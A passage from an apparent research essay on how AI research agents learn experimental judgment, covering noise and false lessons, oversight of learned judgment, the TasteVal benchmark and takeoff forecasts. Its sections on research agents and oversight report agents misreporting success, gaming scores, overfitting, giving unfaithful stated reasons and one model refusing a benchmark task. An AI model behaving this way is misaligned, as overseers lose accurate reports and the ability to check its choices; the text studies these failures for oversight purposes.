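Suppose an agent has spent 50 runs tuning one method and reaches 70% accuracy. A second method could reach 80% after similar tuning, but its first version scores 65%. The agent returns to the first method and gets better at it, which makes the second look even worse. Repeating the comparison would not help, because 65% is an accurate score for the untuned version.

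Levitt and March expect the trap to be less stable when the new method is much better. A learner is more likely to fall into the trap if it quickly learns which method to prefer, and less likely if it quickly learns how to use a new one. March's 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* adds that trying new methods slows improvement at existing ones. Si and colleagues' proposer may have fallen into a similar trap when it settled on two simple changes that were easy to code.

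### The hot-stove effect

A learner that repeats its successes becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. It stops trying them, so it never sees the results that would correct its opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the "hot-stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. The bias particularly affects risky and novel options.

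Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time and the familiar one 50%. Each learner tries the new method once, drops it if that trial fails, and otherwise adopts it. Then 40% of learners permanently abandon the better method. The rest keep using it and eventually learn its true success rate. If those who dropped it believe it never works, the average estimate of its success rate across all learners is 36%.

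The opposite mistake, overrating a method, corrects itself because the learner will use the method again and find out. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias toward underrating remains even if learners try a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. Most Bayesian learners also underestimate an option's value, even though they update their beliefs correctly on the evidence they have. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decision to abandon a strong algorithm after one slow measurement, described earlier, is an example of this bias in a research agent.

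### The best of many useless changes

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect. Each score differs from the baseline only by noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best of the 100 will look about $2.5\sigma$ better than the baseline. If the agent accepts any change that beats a well-measured baseline by $1.96\sigma$, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one.

Real changes differ in quality, so the best-looking one is usually partly good and partly lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the lucky part. If true effects vary with standard deviation $s$ and measurements have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $K$ candidates looks better than it is by an average of

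$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Testing more candidates raises both the true gain and the overstatement.

### How much training runs vary

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models, with about 51 million weights active at a time, in 16 combinations of five published improvements. Sengupta ran every combination at least twice with different random seeds. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0036 nats. Before the repeat runs, a standard statistical method had overestimated the noise by a factor of about six, which hid some real benefits.

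In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the figure was 0.0082 for a model with 300 million weights trained on a small amount of text. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data gave almost as much variation as changing both.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs across five model sizes and found that most behaved very similarly, but a few were outliers. A single comparison that includes an outlier could be badly misleading.

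Test accuracy can be noisier than loss. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of a model with a billion weights. Fine-tuning adds noise too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. The researchers found they had been reporting differences too small to detect.

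*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs are uncommon in comparisons of pre-training methods, and cites two recent studies of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that ran each method only once. An agent that learns from published comparisons can therefore learn false lessons from other people's experiments as well as from its own.

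### How many repeats an agent needs

To detect a true gain of $d$ between two recipes, an agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For a gain equal to $\sigma$, this means 16 runs of each recipe. With the eight runs mentioned in the previous section, the agent would miss such a gain about half the time.

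The table applies the formula to the two measured levels of noise.

| True gain (nats) | Runs of each recipe, $\sigma = 0.0036$ | Runs of each recipe, $\sigma = 0.0082$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 43 |
| 0.002 | 51 | 264 |

The four changes that helped in Sengupta's study had average gains of 0.019 to 0.098, so an agent that already knew the noise level could detect them with one run of each recipe. But these were well-known methods that many researchers had already selected. An agent's own minor adjustments will often have smaller effects.

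The formula requires a good estimate of $\sigma$, which itself takes repeated runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, lists requirements of 1 to 94 runs, which fit the formula, but warns that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude because its noise estimates come from six runs. The number of runs needed also depends on their purpose. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few attempts by a coding agent are enough to pick out a good program, but ranking different agent set-ups takes tens of runs.

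### False lessons in research agents

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes the four attempts at machine-learning papers mentioned earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and the coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments. One paper, on detecting efforts to bypass a chatbot's safety training, was good enough for a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The other three attempts failed.

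In one of these, an agent reported that its method matched the baseline, but the baseline had scored less than a tenth of its published result. In another, the agents used one random seed and a test so easy that the new method and the baseline both got nearly perfect scores, so almost any method would have looked successful, as in Levitt and March's account of good times. In the third, which is very close to superstitious learning, the coding agent attributed unrelated errors to a replacement software library and went back to the familiar, outdated one.

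Trehan and Chopra trace false reports of success partly to the evaluating agent, which read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. They studied only four ideas with models from 2025, so their results show how such errors arise but not how common they are now.

An agent can also draw a false lesson from accurate scores. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. It tried 34 methods, checked them on six models, and overfit to those models. The error on the six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

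Hu and Tang found the same problem when language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one test, a model that started from good instructions appeared to gain 12.5 points while its real accuracy fell by 2.2.

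#### Errors that repeating a run would not reveal

Sengupta at first got a very low loss because a programming error let the network see the next piece of text. Repeating the run would have given the same low loss, because every repeat would have contained the same error. Another change, a gate on the network's attention layers, reduced the loss by 0.019 when added to the plain recipe. That is almost four times the standard error for comparing two single runs, so the gain was probably real. But the gate did not help on average when combined with the other changes, so its benefit depends on the recipe, as Muon's did on Nanochat.

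A good result may also come more from the code than from the idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many programs for the same ideas on 18 prediction tasks. The best programs for the chosen ideas beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points under two ways of running the agents. New programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for much of the difference, so its size is uncertain. But an agent that records "this idea gained 0.80 points" may be crediting the idea with an advantage that came from one program.

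### Repeats and confirmation runs

Wang and colleagues put the cost of a typical experiment at $127, so 16 runs of one new recipe would cost about $2,000. An agent can save money by repeating only the changes that look promising. Suppose it tests 100 changes, of which 10 have a true gain of $2\sigma$ and 90 have no effect. It knows the baseline precisely and accepts a change whose average gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

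| Procedure | Total runs | Real improvements accepted | Useless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each change | 100 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| One run of each, then three fresh runs of those that pass | 122 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Four runs of each change | 400 | 9.8 | 2.3 |

Retesting the changes that passed the first test takes 22 extra runs and removes nearly all the false improvements, as long as the agent judges each change by the new runs alone. It can't recover the real improvements that failed the first test.

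The repeats should include new code when possible. In Ning and colleagues' tasks, most programs scored exactly the same with three different seeds, so writing a new program was more informative than rerunning the old one. In their model, running each program with a second seed is better only if writing a program takes roughly 10 to 13 times the resources of running it. When one more training run would take too much compute, Heineman and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several versions saved near the end of a run. This made small experiments more reliable without extra training, although it can't correct for bad luck that affects the whole run.

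Confirmation has not clearly improved final results. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a new instruction on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind accepting the instruction with the best score, a difference that could be chance. But the rule only divided the same small set of questions, so the experiment didn't test whether adding fresh data would help. Checking the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain and used about a tenth of the evaluation budget, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

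*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested stricter rules for accepting changes on an agent that improved a program for classifying forest land. Without strict rules, up to 20.7% of the changes the agent accepted didn't help on new data. Dividing the allowed error equally among all possible comparisons stopped this, but with 2,000 test examples the total improvement was only 2.35 points. The paper's own method requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, and the agent learns only whether each change was accepted. This method also accepted no false improvements, and it gained 7.02 points, close to the 7.04 gained by simply accepting the best score.

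So false improvements did little harm to the final program in that study. They could do more harm to an agent that uses its records to learn judgment for other problems, because it would apply the false lessons there too. None of these studies tested whether confirmed records lead to better judgment. Sun and colleagues' method would also limit such learning, because the agent never sees the protected scores. As a compromise, *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes guiding the search with a measure that takes little compute and using a separate, protected test to decide what counts as a discovery.

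### Predictions written before each run

Writing down a prediction takes little effort and makes it harder for an agent to explain away a failure. In Jain and Linares's *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an agent designing spacecraft controllers has to state before each run what it expects and what number would count as failure. A separate audit then measures the noise, repeats the best design with new seeds and removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones matter. The final controllers beat the baseline by many times the noise. But the paper doesn't compare this agent with one that made no predictions, so the results don't show how much the predictions helped.

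### Retesting and exploration

Retesting failed ideas is the most direct remedy for the hot-stove effect. The table shows what happens if learners drop a method only after several failures in a row but adopt it as soon as one trial succeeds.

| Failures before dropping a method | Learners who drop one that works 60% of the time | Learners who adopt one that works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
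| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% |

More patience protects good methods but also gives bad ones more chances, a drawback Denrell and March emphasise. But a learner who adopts a bad method will discover the mistake by using it. At $127 per run, retesting 100 failed ideas once each would cost about $12,700, so an agent should start with those whose first results were least certain.

An exploration bonus, like the one Ko and colleagues used, makes that choice automatically. One standard rule picks the option with the highest

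$$\bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the option's average result, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $t$ is the total number of trials, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. An abandoned idea's bonus slowly grows until the agent tries it again. The cost is that the agent sometimes runs experiments it expects to do worse.

Mathematicians have proved that such rules work well for a fixed list of options, but there is little evidence from research agents. The tests of similar methods by Ko and colleagues and by Si and colleagues were too short to settle the question.

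To get out of a competency trap, an agent has to tune the new method properly before comparing it with the old one, not just try it again untuned. Lourie and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings for each model size. At $127 per run, trying that many for one new method would cost about $8,100.

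## Whether human overseers can read judgment learned this way

Someone reviewing an agent's choices could catch some of these false lessons, but only after finding out what the agent has learned. This is easier when the agent learned from people. Researchers often explain in writing why they chose an experiment, so a model trained on their writing learns their reasons along with their choices. Training on outcomes rewards any choice that worked, whatever the reason for it, so an agent trained this way could develop good judgment that nobody can explain.

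Judgment learned from outcomes can still resemble human judgment. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. But the resemblance may be weaker in the parts of a network that matter most for its decisions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

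### Reading the four kinds of stored experience

How much a person can read depends on where the agent keeps its experience.

| Place | What a person can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and notes | Every entry | Whether the agent acts on them |
| Context | Every record the model received | Which records affected the choice |
| Weights | Almost nothing directly | What the agent learned, and from which results |
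| Separate predictor | Its predictions, which real runs can check | Often, the reasons for them |

Logs help a reviewer find flaws in research even when the finished paper is available. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that carry out research and write it up. Both tended to report the experiments that had done best on the test data, which makes results look better than they are. A language model that checked for such flaws was right 51% of the time when it read only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

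Notes are the easiest form to read, but an agent may not use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering agents' stored experience and checking whether performance changed. Replacing full records of earlier attempts with irrelevant ones usually made the agents much worse. Replacing short written lessons with irrelevant text, or even strings of symbols, usually made little difference. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them lowered the success rate, but replacing them with symbols hardly changed it.

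Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that unrelated insight cards helped Sonnet as much as relevant ones. Zhao and colleagues studied tasks such as answering questions and using websites, so their result may not hold for research. Still, overseers shouldn't assume that a sensible set of notes explains an agent's choices.

If the experiment records are in the model's context, an overseer can remove some and ask the model again to see whether its answer changes. LM2LM did something similar by scoring the same ideas with old and new records. Judgment is hardest to read when it is learned in the model's weights, because an overseer can't easily remove one experiment's effect from them.

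### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The closest precedent for reading such judgment comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players didn't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. If $z_t^+$ is the network's internal activity at step $t$ of the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same step of a worse one, they looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

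$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step. The vector then represents something that the better plan has more of, which they call a concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

To find which of these vectors were useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving it. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter compared each remaining concept with the patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games and in human games. It removed 27.1% of those, because human games could explain them about as well as AlphaZero's could. Less than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

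Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, but were never told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
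| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation, so the result is less certain than it looks.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. A strong player can follow this explanation after seeing the moves, but few would have looked for the idea.

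The study is fairly good evidence that people can learn some of the judgment a machine has acquired without human examples, and that they can learn it from worked cases even when nobody can describe the idea well in words. But the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, a possibility raised in the paper.

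The study also provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers' filters kept only what another program could learn quickly. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, but experts can't assume that a research agent's judgment is better than theirs. Its odd choices may be mistakes.

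Research would also be harder to teach this way. AlphaZero's search produces good and bad continuations for any position with very little computation, while each worked example from a research agent needs at least one real experiment.

### Experiment cards

Another approach is to make the agent leave a readable record as it works. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, the study of robot navigation mentioned earlier, does this with a card for each experiment. Before the run, the agent writes down its reason for the experiment, what it expects, and what result would prove it wrong. It can't change these entries once the run starts. Afterwards it adds the score, a separate account of what it found and how it interprets the finding, and the next open question.

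The cards let a reader follow one successful line of work from start to finish. After two attempts to improve a simulated robot failed, the agent traced the failures to the training demonstrations, in which the expert controller never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames. The agent generated new demonstrations that included sidestepping, which produced the best of the study's trained controllers. A person can check each step of that argument against the data, wherever the idea came from.

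The cards also made it harder to relabel a failure as a success. In one case, the agent improved the score by 2.6 points but recorded its hypothesis as false because it had predicted a gain of at least 3.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* also tested whether stored human taste improved the loop. One version consulted a program that answered questions using a map of one researcher's preferences, and the other did not. Both versions disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and neither was clearly ahead on scores. Different researchers ran the two versions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the taste program. The program's numerical predictions were often wrong even when the designs it proposed won. So a card can show that an agent chose well for reasons that turned out to be false, which would be missing from a log of scores.

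### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A card stores the reason the agent gave for a choice, which may not be what caused it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. A list of sound arguments for an experiment can fail this test if the agent would have chosen the experiment without them.

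In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a small reasoning model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning included the claim that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A research agent could also favour the first experiment in a list and justify it with a good argument.

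Written reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning disclose their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that the reasoning can even contain enough information to support the answer without the model having used that information. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is more encouraging for a choice that requires a long calculation than for a quick preference between two optimizers.

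Training can also shorten the reasoning, as it did for Si and colleagues' proposer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports, based on its pre-release tests, that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them.

#### Asking a model what it has learned

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model can describe preferences that it learned only from examples of choices. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences. One might care a lot about a flat's ceiling height and very little about its size. When the model was asked how much weight each person gave to such features, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights inferred from its choices. Training it on examples of accurate reports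 raised the correlation to 0.74 for imaginary people who were not in those examples.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first part with open models and tracked the results through training. Early in training, a model with 32 billion weights already chose well, and its actual preferences correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones. But its descriptions of those preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never described their preferences accurately. A research agent might likewise become good at choosing experiments long before it can explain how it chooses them.

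Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to tell models with accurate reports from the others without reading the reports. They measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing the choice. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical patterns. This is promising, but each preference was a weighted sum of five known attributes. Research judgment is much harder to write down, and nobody has true attribute weights to compare it with.

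#### Testing an explanation by changing the question

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when someone changes the prompt. They separately tested three current tools for reading a network's internal activity, and with each one a strong model predicted the effects of changes no better than when it only read the conversation. Models trained to explain themselves gave explanations that helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

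Changing the prompt worked much better, and a full investigation cost only $1 to $2. An overseer could test a research agent the same way by reordering the candidate experiments, or by replacing the name of a famous optimizer with a neutral description. If the recommendation changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The test needs no training run because it concerns only the agent's choice, but it can't reveal causes that nobody thinks to vary.

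### When experts find a recommendation odd

When an agent recommends an experiment that experts consider pointless, it may have noticed a real pattern, it may have learned a false lesson from a lucky run, or it may be pursuing a score in a way the experts wouldn't want. The experts can't tell which from the agent's explanation, so they need evidence from results.

#### Track records

The experts could look at how the agent's earlier odd recommendations turned out. Running 20 such experiments at $127 each would cost about $2,500. If 12 succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 36% to 81%. That would show the agent is much better than someone who is right 10% of the time, but not that it beats someone who is right half the time.

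The record is also biased if the experts run only the recommendations they already like, which is the same hot-stove effect in the overseers. They can fix this by also running a random sample of the recommendations they would have rejected. Even then, a good record on small models is weak evidence that the recommendations will work on large ones.

#### Predictions on held-out experiments

The experts learn more from each run if they and the agent write down probabilities first. Say the agent gives each of ten odd experiments a 70% chance of success and the experts give each 20%. If $s$ of them succeed and $f$ fail, the results favour the agent's forecasts over the experts' by a factor of

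$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^{f}.$$

The factor is about 340 in the agent's favour with seven successes and about 210 in the experts' favour with two. Ten experiments can therefore settle a strong disagreement if they are independent, but ten variants of one optimizer would count for much less.

Accurate forecasts are good evidence that the agent understands the experiments, but they don't show that it has the right goal, because an agent with a different goal could forecast just as well.

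#### Small confirmatory tests

The experts can also run a small version of the recommended experiment. This is often the simplest check, but noise and scale limit what it can show, just as they limit the agent's own experiments. A test that uses the agent's own score also can't reveal a difference in goals. In the earlier example where Gemini-3.1-Pro gamed the score on a programming task, repeating the measurement would only have confirmed the higher score.

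To detect a difference in goals, the experts need measurements that the agent wasn't trained to improve. They could check whether a change that lowers the loss also makes the model better at useful tasks. They could also give the agent problems where the experiment that would raise the score differs from the one that would answer the question, and see which it recommends.

All these checks work best for short, cheap experiments, where the experts could simply test the recommendation. They are least useful for a training run that takes three months or a research direction that may take years to pay off. The experts can't collect 20 such results before deciding, so they have to rely much more on the agent's stated reasons.

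## Expert comparisons and forecasts of AI progress

Overseers have more reason to trust an agent's odd choices if the agent has already beaten experts at the same kind of work. The most direct comparison with experts so far is TasteVal, a benchmark Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. The results also interest forecasters because some models of AI progress depend heavily on how quickly research judgment improves.

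### Forty hours on one chip

TasteVal has eight machine-learning tasks, including choosing data for pre-training and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data. They published one task that they had left out of the test. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. Every language counts equally towards the score, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

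Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 and must finish within 120 hours. The researcher runs one experiment at a time, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code whether the researcher is a person or a model. A monitoring program rejects any experiment description so vague that the coder would have to make research decisions. Another stops the coder from putting suggestions in its reports.

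The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The benchmark compares each model's average over six attempts with the best expert attempt on each task, which favours the experts.

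### Calculating the compute multiplier

The compute multiplier compares how much experimental computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the worse of the two final scores.

Suppose a model and an expert each have 40 hours. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes with a lower score, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

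The worse attempt always counts as having used all 40 hours. An expert who reached their final score after 10 hours would still count as having needed 40, so the method can exaggerate differences in both directions.

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the score in half the time on the same chip. This is more useful than reaching it in the same time with half as many chips, because the time saved allows more rounds of learning from results.

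The performance multiplier compares only final scores and does not account for compute. It is 0 for a deliberately naive solution and 1 for the best expert's solution. The table gives both measures for some of the 20 models.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
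| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts among the models in their standard set-up. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its result barely changes when every researcher is compared on the other seven.

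### Faster, but not much further

Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The performance multiplier doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be real. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so a model that ends up slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier. Opus 5.5 improved on the naive solution by only 14% more than the experts did, but it needed less than half as much compute to match them. That saving would be very useful to a laboratory short of chips, but it doesn't show that models are finding solutions far beyond what experts can.

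The models also have weaknesses that don't show up in the final scores. The strongest experts measured the noise in their first experiment, then ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than that noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so its records would contain more of the false lessons described earlier. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, and rarely stopped one because the idea looked bad.

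To see how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Better submissions were more likely to combine several published methods, and a few changed the structure of one. None had a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% tuning an existing recipe, 72% combining known methods and 8% modifying one. Forty hours on one chip may give little opportunity to invent new methods.

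### What the comparison leaves out

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. It also compares finished models, which differ in many ways, so its scores can't show why one model has better judgment than another. Opus 5.5 may have better judgment than GPT-5.2 because it practised on more experiments, read more text or reasons better.

Raising Opus 5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its multiplier from 0.58 to 1.29, with no change to its weights. Newer models also make better use of results within an attempt. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the first 30 GPU-hours in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. This is within-problem search memory, which the model loses when the attempt ends. To measure the effect of experience, researchers could train two copies of one model, give only one of them a large set of experiment records, and test both on TasteVal.

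Tests based on citations come closer to measuring how well a model chooses problems. In *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), for example, models judge finished papers, and citations partly reflect whether other researchers thought the question mattered. But the papers have already been cited when a model takes such a test, so it may remember which ones became well known. In TasteVal, nobody knows how an experiment will turn out when the model proposes it.

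### Research judgment in two takeoff models

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to being far better than people at almost everything. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts how long this period will last. It is the successor to the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025.

The model has a separate variable for research judgment, which it calls research taste. In simplified form, software improves at the rate

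$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X.$$

$S$ is software efficiency, $T$ is research taste, and $X$ is experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and chips. $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Doubling either $T$ or $X$ doubles the rate of progress. Once AI has automated coding, the supply of chips limits $X$, so further progress depends much more on taste.

An AI's taste grows with its effective compute, which is the computing used to train it multiplied by software efficiency. Each doubling of effective compute brings $m$ doublings of taste. Suppose software efficiency doubles while the number of chips and experiment throughput stay the same. Taste then rises by a factor of $2^m$, but further improvements are $2^\beta$ times as hard to find. The next doubling therefore takes

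$$2^{\beta-m}$$

times as long as the last one. With $\beta = 1$ and $m = 1.2$, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that takes 10.4 months. With $m = 0.8$, the next one would take 13.8 months.

When $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling is faster than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The simplified equation then reaches infinity in a finite time, but the full model caps taste. Since August 2026, the full model has also included the time needed to retrain an AI before new methods take effect. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), that change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

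#### Where experience enters

The AI Futures Model has no variable for experience. If a laboratory trained its agents on 10,000 experiment records, the model would leave their taste unchanged unless someone raised $m$ by hand. The model in effect assumes that whatever agents learn from experiments accompanies gains in general capability.

Sourbut's comment *Research is exploration*, which treats taste as a stock that researchers build up from experiments and that loses value as a field moves on, suggests a different equation. A simple version would be

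$$\frac{dT}{dt} = aX - \delta T,$$

where $a$ is how much taste an agent gains from each experiment and $\delta$ is how quickly old taste loses its value. With a fixed number of experiments per month, taste would level off at $aX/\delta$. It could keep rising only if agents learned more from each experiment or their lessons stayed useful for longer. A taste-only singularity would then be harder to reach on a fixed supply of chips. Nobody has measured $a$ or $\delta$ for research agents, so it is unclear which equation is closer to the truth.

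#### The Davidson and Eth model

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask a similar question without separating out taste. In a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, computing for experiments stays constant and research labour is proportional to the level of software. A simple equation for this is

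$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}, \qquad L \propto S,$$

where $L$ is research labour, $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to it, and $c$ is a constant.

The equation has the same form as before, with $\lambda$ in place of $m$. If software doubles, so does research labour, and the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. But here "more labour" covers everything that better software gives a laboratory, such as more copies, faster copies and better judgment. An agent that learned to choose better experiments would count as a software improvement, so it is even harder to separate the effect of experience from that of general capability.

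There is some reason to combine research taste with speed, coding and coordination when forecasting AI progress. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* points out that better taste adds to gains in the other three, so progress could accelerate even if taste alone isn't enough. The AI Futures Project prefers to keep taste separate because it expects taste to be the main cause of any software-driven acceleration. This approach lets researchers measure taste directly and put the result into the model.

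### Putting TasteVal's result into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn used parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had set in August 2026. They first compared the compute multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Under Kokotajlo's parameters, taste doubles about every 8 points.

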